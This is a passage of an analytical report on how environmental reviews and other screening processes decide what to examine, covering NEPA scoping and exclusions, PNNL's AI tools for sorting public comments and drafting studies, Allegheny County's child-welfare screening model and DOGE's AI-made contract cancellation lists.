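A scope can therefore cover many topics and still be narrow. Suppose a project will have ten significant effects, seven of them of familiar kinds. An authority that studies all thirty topics on its standard list finds those seven, so its scope has 70% recall. Adding another twenty standard topics makes the report much longer but leaves recall at 70%. Anyone judging the study by its length, or by how few of the proposed topics the authority dropped, would think it very thorough.

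Snell and Cowell argued that motives matter even when more gets studied, because the extra topics came from existing standards and habits and so did little for the risks most likely to be missed. I find this convincing as an account of the incentives, but the evidence is limited. They relied on what practitioners said and did not check a sample of finished studies to count the missing effects. Becker and Wood's respondents give some independent support, since they ranked accident risk and climatic factors among their lowest concerns. But both surveys are more than twenty years old, and practice may have changed, especially on climate.

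The same article compares two scoping reports for essentially the same project, the redevelopment of part of the army's estate. Two preferred bidders each sent a report to the planning authority in spring 2003. The first bidder's report was 98 pages long, plus figures and appendices. It even proposed sub-headings for the later study, but it didn't make clear why certain issues were significant enough to include, and it didn't consider effects on the local micro-climate.

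The second bidder's report was shorter and written for non-specialists. It considered the microclimate and construction waste, and explained why it left both out of the full study. A planning officer found it easier to work with, because the consultees' comments on the first report strayed into the merits of the scheme.

Neither bidder planned to study the micro-climate. But the second bidder stated the exclusion and gave a reason, which someone who disagreed could dispute, while a reader of the first report might never have thought of the subject. These two reports are only an illustration, and a planning officer's convenience is not a measure of environmental quality. Neither bidder consulted the wider public, and both relied on the authority's existing planning guidance to identify people's concerns.

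### Actions that skip the study

In the United States, most federal actions never reach scoping. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* uses the largest public dataset of NEPA documents, with about 120,000 documents. Of the energy-related actions in the dataset, 91% had categorical exclusions.

This may be appropriate. An agency is supposed to create an exclusion only if its records show that actions of that kind normally do little harm, and it makes no sense to write a long study of every routine permit. The Clean Air Task Force also found that agencies were more likely to look closely at large solar projects than at small ones, which is how the system is meant to work. The 91% is a share of actions, with a minor repair and a major power line weighted equally, so it doesn't measure what share of the total environmental harm goes unstudied.

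The 91% also doesn't measure the screening's recall. People could check a random sample of what was excluded, as in the complaints office, but they would need a list to draw from. The Department of the Interior's rule requires no documentation for ten of the twelve exclusions on its department-wide list, as was already the case in 2008. The Clean Air Task Force recommends that all agencies publish their exclusion decisions, and notes that data from some important agencies are still limited.

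Agencies guard against bad exclusions with a list of extraordinary circumstances that require a closer look. The Department of the Interior has shortened its list. One item it removed covered actions with highly controversial environmental effects or unresolved conflicts over the use of resources. The department said that people often misread this item as covering any controversy about a project, and that a remaining item, on highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, was enough. That may be true, but a dispute among outsiders is one of the few ways an agency could learn that its own presumption is wrong.

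Bureaus within the Department of the Interior can also use another agency's exclusions and combine several to cover one larger action. This saves work, although several small actions can do more harm together than any of them does alone. The list of excluded classes can also grow. The department's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Procedures for the Bureau of Land Management* proposed a new exclusion for managing the density of forests and woodland.

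### An oil railway in Utah

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* gave agencies much more freedom to set the scope of their environmental reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the case concerned a proposed railway of about 85 miles that would connect Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The line's main purpose was to carry more of the basin's waxy crude oil to refineries elsewhere.

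The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, prepared an environmental impact statement that did not examine in detail how more drilling would affect the basin, or how more refining would affect already heavily polluted communities on the Gulf Coast. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington ruled for them on this point, reasoning that everyone agreed the railway was meant to expand oil production, and that the board could refuse approval if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

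All eight justices who took part reversed that ruling, for two different reasons. The five in the majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, even if those projects are foreseeable and would not happen without the railway. The agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project in front of it, and courts should accept that line if it falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three gave a narrower reason. A railway must carry any lawful freight, so the board could not have rejected this one because of the oil, and it had no power to act on any harm it might have found by studying the refineries.

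I think the narrower argument is stronger, because it is hard to say that missing information settled a decision it could not have changed. But that argument depends on a view of the board's powers that the appeals court had disagreed with. The majority's rule goes further, because it also protects an agency that could have acted on the information and chose not to collect it.

There is also a good practical argument for the majority's view, because chains of effects have no natural end and judges are badly placed to say where a study should stop. But under the rule, it matters how a developer divides up its plans. Mulvihill notes that developers in Canada may argue that a mine is separate from the highway that serves it. If every agency studies only its own piece, the combined effects may go unstudied.

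Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, likewise conclude that the Court narrowed what agencies must examine. Agencies may still choose to study more. The decision did not concern a project's stated purpose, so it did not overrule the Marion case. But the majority's call for deference also covers the choice of "feasible alternatives", and an agency in the Corps's position would now have a better chance of winning.

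### Which safeguards still bind

For decades, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, did much to open up scoping in the United States. The council withdrew them in April 2025, after President Trump revoked the order behind them, leaving each agency to write its own procedures. The Department of the Interior announced in *Trump Administration Delivers Historic NEPA Reform* (2026) that it had rescinded more than 80% of its NEPA regulations and moved most of them to a handbook. The department can change a handbook more quickly than regulations, and several commenters objected that a handbook is also harder to enforce. The department replied that its procedures had been in guidance until 2008.

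The Department of the Interior's main argument for the reform is that reviews take too long. Critics pointed out that the median time for an environmental impact statement fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024. The department answered that agencies had also finished far fewer statements, 232 compared with 621, which might explain the improvement, but it did not show that this was the reason. Even so, the 2.4-year median is above the two-year limit that Congress set in 2023, so the department did have a legal problem to solve.

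The safeguards have fared differently:

- **Comment on the scope.** An agency planning a full statement must publish a notice and invite comments on alternatives, effects and relevant studies. Congress put this in the statute in 2023, so no agency can drop it. US law thus guarantees public comment at the very stage British practitioners thought was too early.
- **Comment on a draft.** The old regulations required this, and the Interior Department no longer does. Its bureaus have continued to invite comments on some drafts, including for timber and oil projects, but they can choose when. The Rend Lake mistake shows the risk, since the Corps discovered it only after people had read the finished statement.
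- **The no-action alternative.** This is a description of what would happen if the agency did nothing. The Department of the Interior now encourages it but does not require it, on the grounds that a study describes effects as changes from present conditions anyway. Present conditions are not always a good guide to the future without the project, however. In the budget example from the previous section, a proposer could get more by making the status quo look worse than it was, and a published no-action alternative gives outsiders something to check.
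- **Reasons for rejected alternatives.** The old regulations told agencies to explain briefly why they had eliminated an alternative from detailed study. With those gone, the general rule is that courts ask whether an agency's action was "reasonable and reasonably explained", in the words the Congressional Research Service quotes. A bare omission can still lose in court, but a short explanation may now be enough.
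- **No deciding beforehand.** The Interior Department's handbook still limits what a bureau may do while a review is under way. This stops an official from committing to a project early. It does not stop anyone from defining the purpose so narrowly that only one project fits.

The handbook also requires a bureau preparing an environmental assessment to document where it stopped studying a project's own distant or later effects. For the effects of separate projects, the wording quoted by the Department of the Interior is weaker. A bureau explains where it stopped if it decides that studying those effects would be useful. A bureau that decides to ignore them altogether apparently doesn't have to explain why, even though an outsider would most want a reason in that case.

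Other changes give applicants more influence over the early stages. Under the Department of the Interior's procedures, applicants can now prepare their own environmental impact statements, and the stated purpose of a project must take their goals into account. The department points out that officials do not have to adopt those goals, and that its 2008 rules also told officials to consider what applicants wanted. According to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), a project's sponsor can also pay for a faster review, which cuts the time for a full statement to one year. The shorter deadline gives officials less time to question the purpose an applicant has supplied.

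These rules apply only to the Interior Department, and other agencies have written their own. They all share the statutory comment period at the start of a full statement. This is the only point at which the agency must invite anyone to propose a question, so much depends on who, or what software, reads the comments.

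## AI tools in environmental review and public consultation

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, has been developing PermitAI, a set of AI tools for NEPA reviews, since 2023. Most of the tools help staff find or write documents, but two affect earlier decisions. CommentNEPA sorts public comments, including those on what a study should cover, and PermitCE helps staff decide whether a project qualifies for a categorical exclusion.

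### The PermitAI tools

PNNL describes eight applications:

| Tool | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA | Finds past review documents and answers questions about them | Research |
| PermitLex | Searches 857 federal court decisions on NEPA | Research |
| PermitReg | Checks legal citations against official sources | Checking |
| WriteNEPA | Drafts parts of environmental studies | Drafting |
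| EngageNEPA | Lists notices and meetings open to the public | Public notice |
| CommentNEPA | Extracts, sorts and summarises public comments | Scoping and later comment periods |
| PermitCE | Recommends categorical exclusions and helps write the evaluation | Screening |
| NEPA-MCP | Lets AI agents look up wetlands, habitats and other data for a site | Screening |

SearchNEPA is the oldest, launched in late 2024. Its testers come from the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior, the Army Corps of Engineers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. PNNL's slide presentation *PermitAI* reports more than 700 testers and also lists the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among agencies that have joined or are joining.

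Search and drafting tools can also influence a study's scope. Staff who start from the most similar past studies may repeat those studies' omissions, much as British consultants worked from a standard list of topics. But staff who search have at least chosen the question, while a sorted set of comments reflects choices that the software or its instructions made before anyone opened it.

### How a letter becomes a set of comments

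A single public comment letter can raise issues for several agency specialists, such as those who work on water and birds. *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff usually process these letters. They number each letter and record who sent it. They then split the text into passages, label each passage "comment" or "non-comment", and assign each comment to a subject category so that the right expert can consider it.

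Only passages labelled as comments go on to an expert. Parker and colleagues define a comment as a passage that expresses a distinct idea and includes context and a request that an expert should examine. A non-comment has neither context nor a specific request. If a resident writes that a creek floods every spring but asks for nothing, the passage has context without a request. Neither definition clearly covers it, although it may be what the water specialist most needs to know.

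PNNL's researchers tested whether language models could do the splitting and sorting. One prompt listed all the categories from the planned report, which was apparently for a nuclear plant. Fourteen were subjects for study, such as hydrology and waste management. Nine more came under the heading "Comments that are Peripheral or are not Significant". These included safety, energy costs, the need for power and a category called "Peripheral or Outside of Scope Miscellaneous".

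If someone wrote that the region did not need the plant's electricity, the model would have filed the objection as peripheral, however well it read the letter. That may be legally correct, since the heading cites a federal regulation and an agency does not have to reopen every question in every review. But the people who wrote the list had already made that choice, and the model applied it. Someone who checked only whether each comment was in the right category would have found nothing wrong.

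With a simpler prompt that did not list the categories, six models closely matched the human sorting of one short letter, but they did not recognise the out-of-scope topics, which the prompt had not mentioned. Every model failed on a government agency's official scoping letter about a power plant, returning email headers, a signature and contact details instead of the letter's substance. That failure is easy to notice if anyone looks at the output, but it would be harder to catch a model that returned six of the letter's eight points.

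Parker and colleagues also trained a model to label single sentences as comments or non-comments. In the one test for which they give detailed scores, its recall was 0.91 for comments and 0.17 for non-comments. The F1-scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of sentences given a label that actually belong to that category), were 0.70 and 0.27. These figures imply that the letters contained roughly 80 non-comments for every 100 real comments. The model would have kept 91 of the comments and about 70 of the non-comments, so 9 comments would have been lost and staff would still have had most of the text to read. Labelling every sentence a comment would have given about the same F1-score for comments and lost none. Parker and colleagues considered the model accurate enough to be useful, but these scores are weak support for that.

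They warned, however, that if the software does not recognise part of a letter, "a relevant comment may not be discovered and addressed". As a remedy, they planned an interface that would let a person click on a missed sentence to mark it as a comment. This works if the person reads the whole letter, which is the task the software was meant to shorten.

### What CommentNEPA finds and misses

CommentNEPA, which grew out of this work, processes letters in four steps. A language model first summarises each letter. It then uses the summary and the original letter to list the writer's concerns, supporting each with quotations. Next it assigns each concern to one or more categories, and finally it summarises each category with references to the letters. At each step the model critiques its output and generates a new version, and the software keeps the version the model rates best.

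In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) compared the software's results with experts' earlier work on 1,616 letters. The letters concerned a solar energy plan for western public lands, permits for the accidental killing of migratory birds, and licence renewals for a nuclear power plant and a nuclear fuel factory. PNNL designed the software to improve with expert feedback, but it ran without any.

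CommentNEPA quoted 23% of the sentences that experts had selected as part of a comment, and 74% of the sentences it quoted were ones the experts had selected. Its recall for categories was 50%, so when an expert found a subject in a letter, the software found it there about half the time. Its precision for categories was 38%, so about three in five of the categories it assigned did not match the experts'.

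The 23% is the less worrying of the two recall figures, because experts often mark long stretches of text, while CommentNEPA looks for the few sentences that best support each concern. In one typical letter about the solar plan, the experts had marked an entire excerpt as a comment on the government's preferred alternative. CommentNEPA quoted four sentences from it, which gave the writer's main objection and the alternative the writer wanted but left out some of the reasoning.

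The difference in quoting style does not explain the missed categories as easily. Raab and colleagues point out that the solar plan had 62 categories, many of them easy to confuse. Their test counts a concern filed under the wrong heading as a miss, although an official who read the summary for that heading might still see it. The true loss is therefore probably less than half, but they did not establish how much less. They also left open whether critical information disappears, especially from long letters.

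CommentNEPA quoted a smaller share of the text as letters got longer. Raab and colleagues suggest that models may miss passages in long documents or tend to choose few quotations. Either would be a particular problem for detailed technical letters.

The software is also more likely to miss a point entirely when fewer people make it. Suppose it misses a given concern in half the letters that raise it, and that the misses are independent. A concern raised in one letter then has a 50% chance of being lost, while one raised in five letters has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). The agency would almost certainly hear a common complaint but could easily miss a correction that only one person knew to make, such as a note that an existing pipeline has spare capacity. In practice the misses won't be independent, because the same model reads every letter with the same instructions, so it could miss an unfamiliar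 point in all five.

Such losses can change projects. Stava and Thogmartin (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, report that agencies changed a project's alternatives in 78 environmental impact statements and credited public comments in 69 of them. Agencies also changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 of 108 statements, and credited comments in all 45. These are the agencies' own explanations, and an agency may credit the public for a change it already wanted. Still, the figures suggest that comments are more than a formality.

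PNNL has since reported better results, but in less detail. According to its slides, CommentNEPA extracted and classified comments "generally similarly" to experts in more than ten uses, with material from the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Land Management. The slides give an average time saving of 94%. Language models have improved a great deal since the 2025 test, so a real improvement is likely. But "generally similarly" could describe a tool that finds all the common concerns and misses the rare ones. Recall for points that appear in only one or two letters would be more informative. PNNL now has a benchmark for splitting, categorising and summarising comments, called Comment-Bench, that could be a basis for measuring this.

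Users of the current version can supply the categories or let the AI propose them, move comments between categories, and regenerate the summaries. Categories drawn from the letters could give an unexpected subject its own heading, where a fixed list would put it under "miscellaneous". The British government's Consult tool also groups consultation responses into themes. Whether users or the AI choose the categories, someone has to check whether they leave anything out, and reading only the summaries won't show that.

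### Recommending that a project skip the study

PermitCE is used earlier than CommentNEPA and may end the process before the public can comment. The chat tool helps an official describe a project, recommends categorical exclusions that might apply, and compares the recommendation with similar past decisions. It also checks the project's description and location for extraordinary circumstances.

The tool's mistakes are less likely to come to light when it wrongly recommends an exclusion than when it wrongly suggests that none applies. If an official accepts a mistaken exclusion, nobody studies the effects in detail, whereas if the tool misses a valid one, staff lose time and the applicant will probably complain. Comparing recommendations with past decisions helps catch eccentric ones, but it won't reveal that agencies have been using an exclusion too generously for years.

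The maps in NEPA-MCP, the tool that looks up environmental data, show which sources loaded, which returned nothing and which failed. An official can therefore tell a site with no recorded wetlands from one where the wetlands database did not respond, which could otherwise look the same. The maps still don't show wetlands that nobody has recorded.

Pressure to automate this step comes from both the executive branch and Congress. The federal guidance *Minimum Functional Requirements and Implementation Paths* asks agencies to develop screening systems that help staff decide quickly whether an exclusion applies. A House bill, H.R. 4503, sponsored by Democrat Scott Peters and Republican Dusty Johnson, would digitise NEPA permitting and let agencies use AI to help draft impact statements, with human oversight. It would also let them use AI to help determine whether applications are complete and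 whether exclusions can apply.

The benchmarks that PNNL lists cover question answering, drafting, data extraction and comment processing, but not the choice of an exclusion. This gap is important because exclusions are so common. An agency could start to fill it by testing PermitCE on past projects whose effects are now known and counting how often it recommended an exclusion for a project that did serious harm.

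### Drafting when someone else has set the scope

PNNL has published far more detail about drafting. With OpenAI, it built DraftNEPABench, a set of 102 writing tasks taken from published environmental impact statements. According to Acharya, Lakha and colleagues in *DraftNEPABench*, 19 experts wrote the tasks and a scoring guide for each. A task includes the project's name, a list of reference documents and detailed instructions for what the section should contain. One task, on land use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls for five paragraphs, the second of which should describe the views, the vegetation and the lights at night.

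Three AI agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) each wrote five drafts per task. Three language models graded the drafts for accuracy, clarity, structure and use of references on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a partly correct draft and 4 a mostly correct one. Claude Code scored highest, averaging 3.75 overall and 3.47 for accuracy. Codex CLI averaged 3.27 and Gemini CLI 2.90. All three beat simpler systems that retrieved passages and wrote from them, which scored between 2.2 and 2.4.

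Experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks and gave Claude Code 4.10. They saw only the draft that AI graders had ranked best of each agent's five, so the score reflects good drafts more than typical ones. But newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so scores would probably be higher today.

Even a perfect score would reveal little about scoping, because the experts had already decided which subjects to cover and which documents mattered. Only one of the 102 tasks was about alternatives, and three were about a project's purpose and need. Acharya and colleagues chose few of these because such sections depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant want. If the Army Corps had given an agent its documents on the Illinois reservoir and asked it to compare single-source options, the agent could have received full marks without mentioning that the city and the water district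 might use separate sources.

The scoring may also penalize drafts that go beyond the original. Graders compared each draft with the published section, and some of these sections contained outdated regulations or lacked citations. When an agent found newer information online, its draft sometimes differed from the published text in useful ways. The AI graders marked such drafts more strictly than the human experts did, who had been told to accept newer information where appropriate. An AI grader might also mark down a draft that raised an effect the original study had missed.

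In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges most of this. It describes the tasks as well specified, with the relevant context available, unlike real permitting decisions, which involve ambiguity and discretion. It adds that models may not point out incomplete or inconsistent source material unless told to. The estimated saving was one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. This gain is worthwhile but modest, and much smaller than the one PNNL reports for sorting comments.

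### Faster sorting and what staff still read

The case for AI sorting is strongest when an agency has thousands of letters. In *CommentNEPA* (2025), a presentation to environmental professionals, PNNL estimated that experts need about five minutes per comment. At that rate, 10,000 comments would take 833 hours. The CommentNEPA tool would take four hours at the speed PNNL now reports, 2,500 comments an hour. The volume of comments is also growing, partly because people use AI to write their letters. An agency that did everything by hand might skim the comments, or invite fewer where the law allows it.

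The experts are not a perfect standard either. Some ("lumpers") keep long passages together, while others ("splitters") divide them into many short comments. The experts' selections varied in length about twice as much as CommentNEPA's quotations, relative to the average. Raab and colleagues treated the experts' choices as correct, so anything the software found that an expert had overlooked was counted as an error. This may have happened with one letter that the experts filed only under livestock grazing, where CommentNEPA also picked out concerns about future transmission lines, wildlife habitat and local communities. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore probably improvements, though nobody has counted how many.

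Traceable quotations are another advantage. The software checks that each quotation appears in the original letter and stores the instructions and output of every step. An official who doubts a summary can trace it back to the writer's words, which is often hard with a contractor's spreadsheet. This protects against invented or distorted comments, but less against omissions, because a missing concern has no quotation to trace.

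Critics of such tools worry that agencies will stop listening to the public. Raab and colleagues at PNNL also warn that misreading or ignoring comments could lead to lawsuits, a loss of public trust and less participation. They responded by keeping the model's tasks narrow and letting experts inspect and correct any output, but experts may not have time to do so. If the 94% saving applied to the five-minute estimate, it would leave 18 seconds per comment, which is enough to check whether a quotation fits its category but not to reread the letter it came from.

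An agency could use some of the time CommentNEPA saves to check for comments it missed. The tool keeps the original letters, so staff could read a random sample of the passages it did not select, and all of the longest letters, where it is most likely to miss something. With 10,000 comments, 50 of the 829 hours saved would allow 600 five-minute checks.

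## Child-welfare hotlines in Allegheny County: calls that are never investigated

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county's Department of Human Services still described the model as in use in October 2026 on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Staff consider every report themselves and can overrule the model's score, so the case is a good test of how much protection people provide when they carry out the triage.

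### How the tool works

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, county staff choose. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that staff investigated 44% of these reports between 2010 and 2019. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.)

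A call screener takes down the allegation, searches the county's databases for the people involved and runs the tool. The tool uses records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and births. The first version also used public-benefits records. Race is not an input. For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

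The tool converts this estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and each point covers about 5% of the child records that the developers used for testing. A score of 20 therefore means that a child ranks in the top 5%, but fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

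High and low scores also set a default, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). If the highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the default is to investigate. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so the score cannot directly influence the investigator's conclusions.

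### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

The county wants to know which children will come to harm, but it has no complete record of harm. The developers had the tool predict court-ordered removal instead, much as the team Passi and Barocas studied used a credit score to stand in for a good lead. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) acknowledged "valid concerns" about this choice. A model trained on removals may predict how the child-welfare system responds to families instead of how much danger their children face, because a removal also depends on someone reporting the family and an investigator finding enough to take to court.

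The first version predicted both removal and whether someone would report the family again, and screeners saw the higher score. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the second prediction partly because a high score could just reflect frequent calls in a custody dispute. Reports were also the most racially uneven step in the process. Removal is a better target on both counts, and a judge has to approve it.

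The county has not always accurately described what the tool predicts. In 2019, it wrote that the tool predicts a later foster care placement, but its 2026 web page says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A screener who believed the second description might take a low score as evidence that a child is safe. A low score is a prediction that a court will not remove the child, which could be true of a child in serious danger whom nobody checks on.

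### What happens after a call is dismissed

An investigation usually produces a finding. When staff decide not to investigate a call, the county often receives no further information, whether or not the child was in danger. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that someone chose to act on.

| | Child was in danger | Child was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **County investigated** | The investigator may find the danger and open a case | The investigator usually finds no need for a case |
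| **County did not investigate** | Usually no record, unless someone calls again or the child goes to hospital | Usually no record |

The developers had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each report. They built the second version of the model from the 45,801 records where the county had investigated, leaving out the other 44%.

A model can score families inaccurately when screeners act on details missing from its data. Suppose two families have identical county records. A neighbour reports that the first family leaves a toddler alone at night, and a school reports that the second keeps missing appointments. The screener sends an investigator only to the first family. A model that uses only the county records learns from the first family's outcome and gives the second family the same score. The second version of the AFST reduces this problem by including the type of allegation,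 but screeners still hear details that no database contains.

Later records can reveal some of the missed cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a mistake whenever staff declined to investigate a report and a child named in it entered foster care within six months. After the county introduced the tool, these mistakes fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These results are encouraging, but the first measure misses any child who never comes to the county's attention again. It also relies on much the same outcome that the tool predicts.

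Hospital records are a more independent check, because they cover children whether or not the county investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's data to records from the Pittsburgh children's hospital that most local children use. Children from high-risk reports had 73% higher odds of a later visit for an injury than other reported children. The difference was smaller for Black children (41%) than for other children (89%).

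As a check, the developers also tested whether the risk scores were linked to hospital visits for cancer, which neglect should not cause, and found no strong link overall. But among non-Black children, those with high-risk reports had 68% higher odds of a cancer visit, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The scores may therefore partly reflect something other than maltreatment, such as how often a family uses the hospital. Hospital records are also a poor measure of neglect that causes no injury, such as leaving a child hungry.

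A randomised trial can avoid much of the problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in Colorado that randomly varied whether workers could see a risk score from a similar tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. The trial counts injuries among all the children in each group, so the comparison can be made without knowing which dismissed reports were mistakes. It is the best evidence that a tool like this can protect children, although it comes from a different county and does not identify the children whom workers missed.

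Allegheny County could learn more by investigating a random sample of low-scoring reports. But this would be harder to justify than rereading discarded complaints, because every check would put a family through an investigation. Screeners already investigate some low-scoring reports, but they presumably choose the most worrying ones, so the county can learn little about the rest from the results.

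### When the scores were wrong

Soon after the launch, a technical fault accidentally tested the county's screeners. Database searches wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw for 11,802 reports with the scores the tool should have shown. Most of the errors were small.

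Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the reports they investigated where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Since investigators never saw the scores, this is good evidence that the screeners had recognised real problems.

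They were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly labeled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label. For most other inflated scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign of correction. Needless investigations intrude on families and can frighten them.

Screeners could correct the tool because they had the caller's account and the original county records, and because they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Because the tool is now ten years old, many screeners may never have worked without it.

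The fault tested only one kind of error, in which the displayed score differed from the one the model should have calculated. The model could also, as designed, give low scores to children facing a type of neglect that rarely leads to removal. Comparing displayed scores with correct ones would not reveal that problem. A screener might still send an investigator after hearing the call, but would be using a different idea of harm from the one built into the model.

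The freedom to override also limits how much good a tool can do. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the AFST launched, screeners investigated 71% of the reports that qualified as mandatory, up from 58%. The tool changed which reports went uninvestigated, but the overall investigation rate stayed near 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many reports as it could.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found from transcripts of discussions among caseworkers that they ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a western US county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Workers with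 access to the scores investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, but this difference faded over time.

### Did screeners narrow the racial gap?

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues concluded that screeners had made the tool's recommendations less racially uneven. The county told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set, and they repeated the analysis within days. The new results appear in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

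| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The second analysis still supported the main finding, but not a finding about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues decided they could no longer say which was more accurate.

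The simulation probably exaggerates the screeners' contribution. It assumes the county would investigate every child the tool rated high risk. That is 58% of all the children, more than screeners investigated in either group. A stricter cut-off might have produced a smaller gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with screeners before its introduction because, they say, the county never meant the tool to work without people.

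Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the study found that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Among the highest-scoring reports, it reduced the gap by 65%. A 2023 draft of the study, which the county cited, put that figure at 83%. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year but later widened again, while the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. The gap in removals also shrank by about half, though that estimate is less certain.

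The two studies are compatible, because people using the tool can produce a smaller racial gap than either the tool or people would alone. They disagree more on how much the tool helped. The table shows almost no change after the tool was introduced, but it covers fewer years and counts children instead of reports. According to Allegheny County DHS, the independent evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, reported a 32% reduction in the investigation gap. The evidence suggests that the tool, as people used it, did not widen the racial gap in investigations and probably narrowed it.

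### Choices the screeners did not make

The ACLU's auditors looked at decisions made before any call came in. One was to show the highest score in a household. In their example, a report concerns the youngest of three children, who scores 5, but the household is classed as high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. The county can reasonably defend this, since its policy was already to assess every child in a report. But when the auditors applied the rule to past data, it classed 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the difference.

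Another decision was to use juvenile probation records, which flagged 27% of Black households and 9% of others. The auditors rebuilt the model without these records and found it almost as accurate by the developers' own measure. It ranked a child who was later removed above one who was not 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the original model. Without the records, fewer of the affected families would have been labeled high-risk. The county had not responded to the audit's findings when the auditors published them.

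Screeners were badly placed to question such choices. As Allegheny County DHS acknowledges, researchers who interviewed them in 2022 found that they did not know what data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some changed the inputs slightly and reran it to work this out. Screeners also felt that the county discounted their feedback on the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not find out what happened to families after their recommendations, so they could not learn from the results.

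The county has since said it plans to train screeners further and give them feedback on their overrides. It is also considering replacing the single score with separate scores for different outcomes, which would make it clearer to screeners that a score depends on what the developers chose to predict.

Families had even less influence over these choices than screeners did. In seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, participants wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. Some thought the money would do more good if the county gave it to families. Allegheny County DHS replied that the groups' concerns did not appear justified and that nobody had shown participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps. That evidence counters the fear that the tool worsens racial bias, but it has no bearing on whether the money would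 do more good if families received it.

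## AI-made lists of US federal contracts and grants to cancel

In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used AI to list contracts and grants to cancel at two US agencies. DOGE was a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and that Elon Musk ran at first. The danger for a contract or grant was being put on the list, whereas in Allegheny County the danger was that a child would be left off the list of families to visit.

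Because of this reversal, someone who checks a list of proposed cancellations can see every threatened item, unlike the official in the complaints office. Checking a sample of the items left off the list would only turn up wasteful contracts that survived. Precision, the share of listed items that should be cancelled, matters more, and a reviewer with enough information, time and authority can improve it by striking items off the list.

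### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the first version of a sorting tool on his second day there. The news organisation ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them.

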